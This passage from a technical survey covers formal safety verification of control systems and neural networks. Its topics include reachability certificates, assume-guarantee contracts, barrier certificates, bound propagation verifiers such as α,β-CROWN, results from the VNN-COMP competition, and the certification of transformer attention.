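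*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to value functions learned by trial and error. The value is a discounted sum of costs over time. The cost is negative inside the target and zero outside, so the value is negative exactly where the controller can reach the target.

They offer two conditions for the solver to check. One is the residual of the differential equation, which bounds the error in the value by the residual divided by the discount rate λ, provided the error at the start of the computation is no larger. The other is the Bellman residual, which compares the value now with the best cost over one time step σ plus the discounted value afterwards. A Bellman residual of ς bounds the error by

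ς / (1 − e^(−λσ)).

With λ = 1 and σ = 0.05, this is about 20 times the residual. Their experiment, again on the double integrator, used the differential equation. For a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, the solver proved that the residual is at most 0.1 for every position and velocity between −2.5 and 2.5.

The result is useful when the target is a goal, but not when it is a failure. The true value is never positive, so W, which is within 0.1 of it, never exceeds 0.1. The outer set, where W ≤ 0.1, is therefore the whole square, and an analyst who treats the target as a failure cannot certify any state as safe. The inner set, where W < −0.1, contains only states from which the controller can reach a goal.

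Even this requires trajectories to stay inside the checked region, a condition that the theorem for the differential equation omits. Suppose a point moves right at speed 1, the solver checks positions from 0 to 1, and the target lies between 2 and 3. With a horizon of 3, every point in the checked region reaches the target, yet the function W = 0 satisfies the equation exactly throughout that region. The equation inside a region does not determine the value of a state whose trajectory leaves it. The theorem for the Bellman residual includes the condition at each step, but the square in the experiment does not meet it, since a point at position 2.5 with positive velocity leaves the square. CARe's theorem also concerns the whole state space, but its solver checks only a bounded region. For a finite horizon, the analyst can close this gap by checking a region large enough to contain every trajectory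 that starts from the states of interest.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray object that such proofs do not certify the controller. The trajectory argument behind ConDR's residual bound partly addresses this objection, because it covers a controller that applies the best input at every instant, but not a digital controller that holds each input for a tenth of a second. Sampling has the advantage of testing the digital controller directly in simulated runs.

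A proof may also apply only to a simplified model. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* combines ordinary training, training on adversarially chosen states, and training guided by a verifier. According to Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, the resulting certificate for a nonlinear system holds only for a piecewise-linear neural network that stands in for the true dynamics. The difference between the network and the true dynamics would need its own proved bound. Tomlin (2025) describes a way to include uncertainty about the dynamics from the start, using data and known limits on the motion to construct a Hamiltonian that is never above the true one. The resulting safe set therefore lies inside the true safe set.

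The table lists the highest dimension in which each method has been demonstrated.

| Method | Statement proved | States covered | Highest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Bansal | Probabilistic: at most a share ε of the set fails under the learned controller, without disturbances | Random draws from the certified set | 9 |
| Muenprasitivej and Aksaray | Probabilistic: at most a share ε fails under any allowed disturbance, for many candidate sets at once | Random draws from the certified set | 3 |
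| Smith and colleagues, global set | Probabilistic: at most a share ε of all sampled pairs is wrongly certified, if the bounds for all time steps hold together | Random pairs from the whole sampling region | 12, evaluated on two-dimensional slices |
| Smith and colleagues, local ball | Probabilistic: at most a share ε of the ball fails | Random draws from the ball | 12 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Deterministic: the learned controller succeeds | Every state in a ball around a tested state | 12 |
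| Solanki and colleagues, 2025 | Deterministic: W is within 0.243 of V | Every state and time in the region, if trajectories stay inside | 2 |
| Solanki and colleagues, 2026 | Deterministic: W is within 0.1 of the true value; informative for goals only | Every state in the region, if trajectories stay inside | 2 |

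## Joining verified components with contracts

An analyst can also verify a system one component at a time. But components affect each other, and a proof about one has to assume something about the rest. An assume-guarantee contract states an assumption about the signals a component receives and a guarantee about its behaviour while that assumption holds. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to the datasheets of components. The procedure has four steps:

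1. The analyst chooses the interface, meaning the signals through which the components affect each other.
2. For each component, the analyst writes down an assumption about the signals it receives and a guarantee about its own state and the signals it sends.
3. The analyst verifies each component alone, against every input that its assumption allows.
4. The analyst checks that the guarantees of the neighbouring components imply each assumption.

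The third step treats the incoming signal as a disturbance with a fixed range, as in the earlier method for dropping variables. Here, though, the analyst can choose the range, and another component must keep the signal within it. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021) point out in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* that an engineer can later replace a component without endangering the whole system, provided the new one satisfies the same contract.

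### The two accounts, solved separately

The transfer rate is the interface in the two-account example. Suppose the manager promises a constant rate c between −1 and 1. The first account's contract assumes that money arrives at rate c. Its balance then falls at rate 1 − c, so it stays positive over a horizon of 1 if it starts above 1 − c. The second account's contract assumes that money leaves at rate c, so its balance stays positive over the same horizon if it starts above 1 + c. The manager's promise satisfies both assumptions, so the two safety guarantees can no longer depend on incompatible transfers.

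A single value of c certifies only part of the safe set. Setting c = 0 gives the earlier no-transfer rule, which covers half the safe states when the balances range from 0 to 2. The union of the sets certified with c = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 covers 75%. In general, m evenly spaced values of c cover m/(m + 1) of the safe states, so 99 values cover 99%.

The union over all allowed c contains every state for which some c between −1 and 1 satisfies

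1 − x1 < c < x2 − 1.

The union equals the true safe set, because both come from the same condition on the transfer rate. Treating the transfer as hostile required both balances to exceed 2. Both methods use the same two one-variable calculations, so the difference in their results comes entirely from the choice of interface and the search over it.

Some of this gain is lost if the manager can only promise to keep the rate within r of c, because each threshold then rises by r and the sum of the balances has to exceed 2 + 2r instead of 2. The search can also require a lot of computation. Ten values for each of p interface parameters give 10^p combinations, and a system that needs a varying transfer rate has more parameters than this one.

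### Searching for compatible contracts

Researchers have looked for alternatives to trying every combination. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) defines contracts with adjustable parameters and uses a function to map the assumption's parameter to the guarantee's. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) chooses the parameters so that convex optimisation, in which every local optimum is global, can check whether a controller can satisfy a contract.

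*A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) describes how neighbouring components can adjust their contracts without a central optimiser. One number sets the size of each assumption and another sets the size of each guarantee. For each component, the algorithm finds the widest range of incoming signals under which it can prove the component safe, then the smallest region in which it can guarantee the component will stay. If influence runs in only one direction, the algorithm starts with the components that affect no others and passes their requirements to the components that affect them. If there are loops, it shrinks the safe regions repeatedly until all the contracts are compatible or the problem for one component has no solution.

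The method finds compatible contracts for one-way networks whenever any exist within the permitted forms. For networks of identical components, it finds a contract common to all of them whenever one exists within those forms. It has no such guarantee for other networks. Tan and colleagues stress that a failed search does not mean the system is unsafe. The analyst can merge several components into one and try again, but this makes the verification problem larger.

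### Circular reasoning and induction over time

Loops also create a logical problem. Suppose component A is safe if B is, and B is safe if A is. Both statements are true when both components are unsafe, so together they don't prove that either component is safe.

Contracts that refer to time can have the same flaw. Suppose each contract promises that if the assumption holds from time 0 to t, the guarantee holds from 0 to t. A two-component version of an example by Saoud and colleagues is

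dx1/dt = √x2, dx2/dt = √x1,

with both variables starting at 0. Each component satisfies the contract "if the other variable stays at 0, this one does too". One solution is that both stay at 0, but x1 = x2 = t²/4 is also a solution. At every moment after the start, both components have already broken their promises, and at no moment does one break its promise while the other still keeps it.

Induction over time repairs the argument under three conditions:

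- All the guarantees hold at time 0.
- If a guarantee holds at every time before T, it also holds at T. Continuous signals and guarantee sets that include their own boundaries ensure this.
- In every loop, at least one component keeps its output guarantee for some extra time δ > 0 after the last moment at which its assumption is known to hold.

To see why these conditions are enough, let T be the latest time up to which all the guarantees hold. The second condition implies that they also hold at T. Under the third condition, one component in each loop keeps its guarantee until T + δ, and the ordinary contracts extend the other components' guarantees to T + δ too. All the guarantees therefore hold beyond T, which contradicts the choice of T. The extra time δ may vary, even if the steps keep getting shorter, because the second condition ensures that the guarantees hold at the limit. *Compositional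 Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses steps of one fixed length instead.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a component copies its input, its output is fed back as its input, and the signal starts at 0. If the input stays strictly between −1 and 1 up to and including some time, the output stays there slightly longer because it is continuous. But the loop allows any continuous signal that starts at 0, including x = t, which reaches 1 at time 1. The guarantee holds at every time before 1 and fails at 1 because the interval excludes its boundary.

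A delay can supply the extra time. If A responds to the value B had 0.1 time units ago, A's output for the next 0.1 units depends only on what has already happened. In the square-root example, the delay keeps both variables at 0 if the initial signal is zero. Sampling the output at intervals has the same effect. But the delay or sampling has to exist in the real system, not just in the model.

Contracts can also be joined in a feedback loop when the guarantee is stricter than the assumption it must meet. Saoud and colleagues consider dx/dt = √w − x, with x starting at 0 and fed back as the input w. If w stays between 0 and 4, x stays between 0 and 2. Because x is continuous, it would need some time to rise from the guaranteed limit of 2 to the assumed limit of 4.

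Many physical models need neither remedy. Saoud and colleagues prove that ordinary contracts are enough, even in loops, if each component's contract guarantees that it stays within a closed set and its rate of change is Lipschitz, meaning that the rate changes by at most a constant multiple of any change in the state and inputs. For example, suppose two rooms start between 0 and 20 degrees and each room's temperature drifts towards the other's. A room at 20 cannot get warmer while its neighbour is at 20 or below, so both stay in the range. The theorem does not cover the square root because its slope is infinite at 0.

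Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, extend the theory to systems whose state can also jump. For these systems, the slack must exceed the largest jump in the output. However, their example of this rule violates its own contract, because an allowed input of 121 makes the state jump to 12.1, above the guaranteed limit of 11.

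### The small-gain condition

Contracts can also be numerical. Let x1 and x2 now stand for the largest values that two signals reach, and suppose that

x1 ≤ a + g1·x2 and x2 ≤ b + g2·x1.

The gains g1 and g2 measure how strongly each signal responds to the other. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives x1 ≤ a + g1·b + g1·g2·x1. If g1·g2 is below 1, it follows that

x1 ≤ (a + g1·b) / (1 − g1·g2).

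With a = b = 1 and equal gains, the bounds are:

| Each gain | Product of the gains | Bound on each signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

When the product is 1, even x1 = x2 = 1,000,000 satisfies both inequalities. The contracts therefore do not rule out signals that grow without limit, although the actual signals may stay bounded. When the product is close to 1, small errors in the gains change the bounds greatly. Raising both gains from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the bound to 200. One gain may exceed 1 if the other is small enough to keep the product below 1. With g1 = 4 and g2 = 0.2, the bounds are 25 for x1 and 6 for x2.

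The algebra is also circular, because the division is valid only if x1 is already known to be finite. Saoud and colleagues avoid this circularity by induction over time. For a component that feeds back into itself, with gain g and offset b, they assume that the input stays at or below A, so the output stays at or below b + gA. This leaves slack if b + gA < A, or A > b/(1 − g). For b = 1 and g = 0.5, A = 2.2 works because the output is at most 2.1. With the same b and g = 0.99, A has to exceed 100. The signal must also start at or below b/(1 − g).

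*A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* extends the small-gain condition from bounds on signals to some temporal properties, such as an event that keeps recurring. As an example, the paper certifies that two connected stretches of freeway have intermittent congestion.

### Barrier certificates for large networks

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is low at every starting state and high at every failure state, and that never rises as the system moves. It proves safety without computing the unsafe set, but finding one for a large network takes a lot of computation. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), methods that build a certificate from smaller pieces mostly use small-gain arguments or related dissipativity arguments.

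Akbarzadeh, Samari and colleagues (2025), in *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks*, handle networks with up to 2,000 state variables. They learn a function Bi and a controller for each subsystem from one noisy recorded run. Each function has to satisfy

dBi/dt ≤ −εi·Bi + ρi·(sum of the neighbours' squared states).

Since Bj is at least φj times the squared size of state j, each neighbour j adds at most (ρi/φj)·Bj. The sum of all the functions therefore falls if each function's decay rate εj exceeds its total influence on the others. If identical subsystems have a decay rate of 1 and an influence of 0.1 per link, each can have up to nine neighbours.

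The computation grows in proportion to the number of subsystems. The guarantee is not probabilistic, but it assumes that the motion is polynomial with terms from a known list, that the connections are known, and that the noise has a known bound. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) extends this line of work to infinitely many subsystems and unknown connections.

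The theorem of Akbarzadeh and colleagues counts the network as unsafe only if every subsystem is unsafe at once, so it does not rule out a single subsystem becoming unsafe. Suppose each of 1,000 subsystems starts with Bi at most 1 and is unsafe only when Bi is at least 2. The sum of the Bi starts at 1,000 or less and never rises, so it cannot reach the 2,000 needed for all of them to be unsafe. But one subsystem's Bi can still reach 2 while the others fall. *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Functions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2020) defines the unsafe set of a network in the same way.

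A different check on the same functions protects each subsystem individually. If the decay rate of every Bi exceeds the total influence it receives, no Bi can rise above 1 while the others are at or below 1. For identical subsystems with symmetric links, the influence received equals the influence exerted, so both checks require the same numerical condition.

### Neural certificates for robots and vehicles

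Neural networks can also represent the local functions. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) trains one Lyapunov function per subsystem. A decrease in a Lyapunov function shows that the system is settling. Together, these functions certify that the whole network is stable.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, add safety. Each agent has a Lyapunov function Vi and a barrier function hi, which here is zero or positive in safe states. The stability condition is

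dVi/dt ≤ λi1·V1 + λi2·V2 + …,

where the influences between agents are non-negative and every eigenvalue of the matrix of λ values has a negative real part. If two agents have decay rates of 1 and influences g1 and g2, this is exactly the condition g1·g2 < 1. The barrier condition has a similar form. It ensures that while all the hi are zero or positive, any hi that has fallen to zero cannot fall further, so no agent can be the first to leave its safe set.

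A neural network verifier checks these conditions one agent at a time. Any counterexample it finds goes into the training data along with 20 slightly altered copies, and training resumes. Zhou and colleagues test the method on four robots that must avoid obstacles while holding a formation, and on a column of four vehicles.

The proof depends on a learned model of the motion. Zhou and colleagues measure the model's error at the points of a grid and use the largest value as a bound everywhere, although the error may be larger between the points. A proved limit on how fast the error can change would let them bound it there too.

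They also propose reusing certificates in larger systems, but their theorem does not cover this because it matches each agent in the new system to a different agent in the verified one, so the new system cannot have more agents. For example, in a chain where each agent's decay rate is 1 and each neighbour's influence is 0.55, the stability condition holds for up to six agents but fails for seven or more, even though the agents in the middle all have identical surroundings. The barrier condition carries over to a longer chain if every agent's surroundings match a verified case, so the analyst would only have to recheck stability.

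### Contracts for perception networks

A neural network that estimates a car's position from camera images is harder to verify, because nobody can write down exactly which images it will receive or what it should output for each. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu et al., 2018) proposed giving such a network a contract and verifying the rest of the system against that contract.

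*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives a perception network's contract from the rest of the system. The analyst first checks that the controller is safe with perfect perception, which exposes faults unrelated to the network. An algorithm then builds a finite model with an error state for any violation, and removes that state and every transition into it. The result is the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Deriving it requires no model of the images but does not prove that the network meets it, so a monitor checks the outputs while the system runs.

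Let y be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and let the controller steer so that dy/dt = −(y + e), where e is the error in the estimate. To keep the car within 0.8 metres of the centre, it is enough that the error never exceeds 0.8 metres. The weakest assumption also permits a brief larger error when the car is near the centre.

Other researchers start from the network's behaviour. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes perception contracts, which over-approximate the network's possible outputs in at least part of the environment. Researchers have built these contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. The proof holds if the network satisfies the contract, but they checked this only on collected data. Suppose the lane-keeping contract limits the error to 0.8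 metres and the network meets that limit on 99.9% of images. At 30 images per second, it would break the contract about once every 33 seconds on average. The test also provides little evidence about weather or roads missing from the data.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this dependence on the environment with a two-level probabilistic guarantee. It verifies a model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals, then validates that model with data from the deployment environment.

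*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs a mapping from the system's state to the image and bounds how the image varies under geometric changes. A verifier can then compute a sound over-approximation of the reachable states. The guarantee applies to a real camera only if the mapping and its bounds cover the images the camera produces. They may not cover glare, for instance, because it is not a geometric change.

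## Bounding a neural network layer by layer

The contracts of Zhou and colleagues and the camera model of Estornell and colleagues rely on a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a region. The user supplies the network, the region and the property. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale in each colour value, and the property might be that the network gives them all the same label. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. It is sound if it never reports a proof when the region contains a counterexample.

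### Why exact answers are expensive

Many networks consist of layers that compute weighted sums and apply a ReLU to each one. A ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which ReLUs were active (had positive inputs), the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, and a linear program could find the worst input. But even a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 possible patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, about 2 × 10^90.

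Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements p, q and r to be true. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The network adds up two kinds of terms:

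- ReLU(1 − p − q − r) for each clause, which is zero for true-or-false inputs only if the clause holds;
- x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

The output can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so proving that the output is always positive means proving that the puzzle has no solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses a similar construction, with up to 100 variables, to test verifiers on problems whose answers are known in advance.

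### From intervals to shared expressions

A verifier can avoid checking every pattern by using set propagation, with the network's layers in place of time steps. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is sound if each computed set contains the layer's true output for every point in the previous set.

The simplest sets are intervals. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons each compute ReLU(x), and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the difference between −1 and 1. The interval for each neuron is exact, but the two intervals don't record that the outputs are always equal. For the difference to reach −1, x would have to be 1 for one neuron and at most 0 for the other. Analyzing the two accounts separately led to the same kind of mistake, because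 it allowed incompatible transfers. But here the property has to hold for every x, so the mistake can only cause false alarms.

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a and b, with a < 0 < b, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a).

These three inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU over this range. If the range does not cross zero, the ReLU is stable, meaning it is linear over the whole range and needs no relaxation.

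Verifiers based on the method CROWN use these inequalities to work backward from the output. To find an upper bound, they take the following steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with a lower line h ≥ αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1.
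3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the neurons in the layer before, collect terms, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. Take the largest value of the resulting linear expression over the input region.

In the example, the difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 the bound is 1, the same as with intervals. With α = ½ the terms in x cancel and the bound falls to ½. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes automatically.

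The bound becomes exact if a single neuron computes ReLU(x) and the network uses it twice, with weights 1 and −1, because the weights then add up to zero before any relaxation. Zonotopes allow the same cancellation because, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, their coordinates are linear expressions that share their unknowns. A zonotope verifier can write ReLU(x) as

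x/2 + 1/4 + e/4, with e between −1 and 1,

and subtracting this expression from itself leaves exactly 0. Two separate neurons would get separate unknowns e1 and e2, and the difference could again be anything from −½ to ½.

Bounds become looser with depth because each layer's enclosure must also cover the unreachable points included in the previous one. This is called the wrapping effect. Loose bounds can also make a stable ReLU look unstable. If a ReLU's true input lies between 0.5 and 1.5, it needs no relaxation, but if the computed range is −0.5 to 2.5, the triangle relaxation adds as much as 0.42 of unnecessary slack, which widens the ranges in later layers.

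Memory limits these methods too. A verifier that stores one linear expression in 150,528 colour values for each of 10,000 neurons needs 6 gigabytes for the coefficients, at 4 bytes each. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard implementations must fit such matrices of coefficients on a single accelerator. They adapt techniques from large-scale model training to spread the matrices over several.

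### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Better slopes cannot improve the bound of ½ when the two neurons are bounded separately. At x = 0, the triangle allows one neuron to output ½ and the other 0, and no inequality involving only one neuron rules out this combination.

Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that this limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier, applies to a whole family of verifiers. For ReLU networks, no convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately can give a tighter result than the triangles. In their experiments, even this relaxation left a large gap between the perturbations they could prove harmless and those known to change the network's answer.

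Later verifiers overcome this barrier by considering several neurons together. One technique adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that relate these neurons and hold for every real input. In the example, adding h1 ≤ h2 and h2 ≤ h1 would prove that the difference is 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines cutting planes with a search that splits the problem into cases.

### Splitting the problem into cases

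Splitting the range of x at zero also solves the example. On each half, both ReLUs are linear, so their outputs cancel and the bound is exactly 0. Branch and bound applies this idea systematically. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. It stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

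Splitting the inputs works well only if there are few inputs, as in set propagation. Halving the ranges of all 3,072 colour values in a small image would produce 2^3072 boxes. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on neurons, treating a ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other. Each split removes that ReLU's triangle. With k unstable ReLUs there are up to 2^k cases, although the bounds often settle a case long before every ReLU in it is fixed.

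Ladner and colleagues report results that suggest how much splitting helps on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. Of 139 true properties, a deliberately simple tool that relies on α-CROWN without splitting proved 54, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved all 139.

The exponential cost still shows up in practice. Ladner and colleagues also describe a test of six image classifiers trained specifically to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and left 2,994 unanswered. For one pair of networks, the results were:

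| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy proved for all small changes | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The verifier may be the only reason the wider network looks less robust. If every unanswered case were safe, the wider network would score higher, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

In principle, a network can be trained so that even interval bounds are enough to verify it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theorems showing that such networks exist, but notes that constructing one is likely to take exponential effort.

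How hard a network is to verify depends on how it computes its output as well as on the output itself. For example, x always equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but when x is between −1 and 1, the second form introduces as much as ½ of slack if a verifier relaxes each ReLU separately. One benchmark in the competition uses software that rewrites networks in a similar way, which leaves their outputs unchanged but makes them harder to verify.

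### What verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, runs all entries on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, and its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 94% of the questions with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 92%. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

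The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | The motion is stable | 80 of 80 |
| Neural safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate is valid at every state | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | All points in a box get the required label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
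| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice meets a specification | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The image keeps its label | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The image keeps its label | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The image keeps its label | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | The image keeps its label | 18 of 18 |

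The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs stable. The overall figure of 94% is also a poor guide, because the sentence filter alone accounts for almost a third of the questions. On the difficult certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60. The α,β-CROWN team designed the vision-transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and left out images that a simpler method could easily verify, so these shares do not apply to images in general.

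The safety certificates matter most for the control problems discussed earlier. Each learned certificate is combined with a controller and a model of the motion in a single network, and the property must hold over the whole bounded state space. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve certificates valid and found counterexamples for the other six, but none has more than six state variables.

### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

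A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. The competition counts a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so undetected errors can earn points. For instance, the tool SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these results are unsound, but the 2026 competition accepted 204 of them as correct.

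Ladner and colleagues count penalised answers, which include false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and CORA had 1 each, SobolBox 2, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. A late bug in Agate had corrupted its counterexamples, so its count is weak evidence of false proofs. Five tools, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had no penalties, which is reassuring but does not prove they are sound.

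Some benchmarks deliberately contain counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. On one such benchmark with 60 questions, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, vibecheck 39, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. Without α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, most false proofs on this benchmark could have gone unnoticed.

Rounding can make even the correct answer ambiguous. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in a different order, so one network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines. The VNN-COMP 2025 organisers told participants that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. They published results with and without a small tolerance, and fifth and sixth place swapped between the two sets.

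Relaxing the limits on the input or output by a tolerance can make a true property false. A proof of the original property and a counterexample to the relaxed one could then both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output meets the condition only to within 0.0001, it still earns points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise another tool's proof.

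A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they do not extend this claim to graphics cards. The proof must also account for rounding in the deployed network, because a result proved for exact real numbers may not hold there.

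A proof-producing verifier would remove the need to trust its code. After branch and bound, it could output the list of cases and the multipliers for each one. A small checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole region, then multiply each case's linear inequalities by its multipliers and add the results. A contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1 shows that the case contains no counterexample. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. However, the proof can grow exponentially with the number of splits. Researchers have been building such tools since at least 2022, and the organisers of VNN-COMP name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

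### What attention adds

Language models are usually transformers, which divide a text into pieces called tokens and use attention layers to combine information from different tokens. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for each token it can attend to. The product of the query and a key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

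A verifier loses correlations in both operations when it bounds their inputs separately. If a query and a key are the same number between −1 and 1, their product is a square, so it cannot be negative, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. In softmax, if two scores are always equal, both weights are 0.5, but a verifier that uses only each score's range of −1 to 1 has to allow weights from 0.12 to 0.88.

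*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the best bound possible from the score intervals alone. At the worst point, every score is at one end of its interval. The verifier sorts the tokens by their effect on the property, and then only has to try each cut-off position in the sorted list. With 49 tokens, it checks 50 combinations instead of 2^49.

The tests used small classifiers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with pixel changes of up to 0.03. With 16 tokens, the method certified 77.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With 49 tokens, the figures were 92.5% and 46.5%. With all ten digits and 16 tokens, the method certified only 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for CROWN. The soundness theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but most of the reported runs used ordinary floating point. Any tighter bound would have to use correlations that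 the score intervals discard.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi see softmax as the main obstacle, but *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the product of queries and keys is what makes the problem computationally hard. If the query can vary and the tokens lie in boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for two tokens. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. The two results are compatible because Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi study the slack that softmax adds once the score intervals are fixed, while Ataei studies the whole attention head.

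Ataei also shows that bounding one operation at a time is loose because it adds up the worst curvature error of each operation, even though a single input may be unable to cause them all. Ataei's alternative keeps the products in one matrix, so the relaxation retains the link between where an attention head attends and what it reads there. Halving the perturbation then reduces the bound's error to about a quarter, compared with about half for interval bounds. On all 144 attention heads of the language model GPT-2 small, the new bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each test covered one head and perturbed the normalised tokens entering it, so the results do not bound the output of the whole model.

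### How far verification of transformers has come

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them unusually small and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one to make verification feasible. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and vibecheck 111. The designers had removed images with known counterexamples, and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's result therefore needs independent confirmation, especially because the tool received ten penalties elsewhere.

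Another benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, and some of these generators contain vision transformers. α,β-CROWN resolved 20 of the benchmark's 21 verification problems, but only five inputs vary. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) says that an established linear bound on the products in attention may be too loose for real-world models, and proposes refining it.

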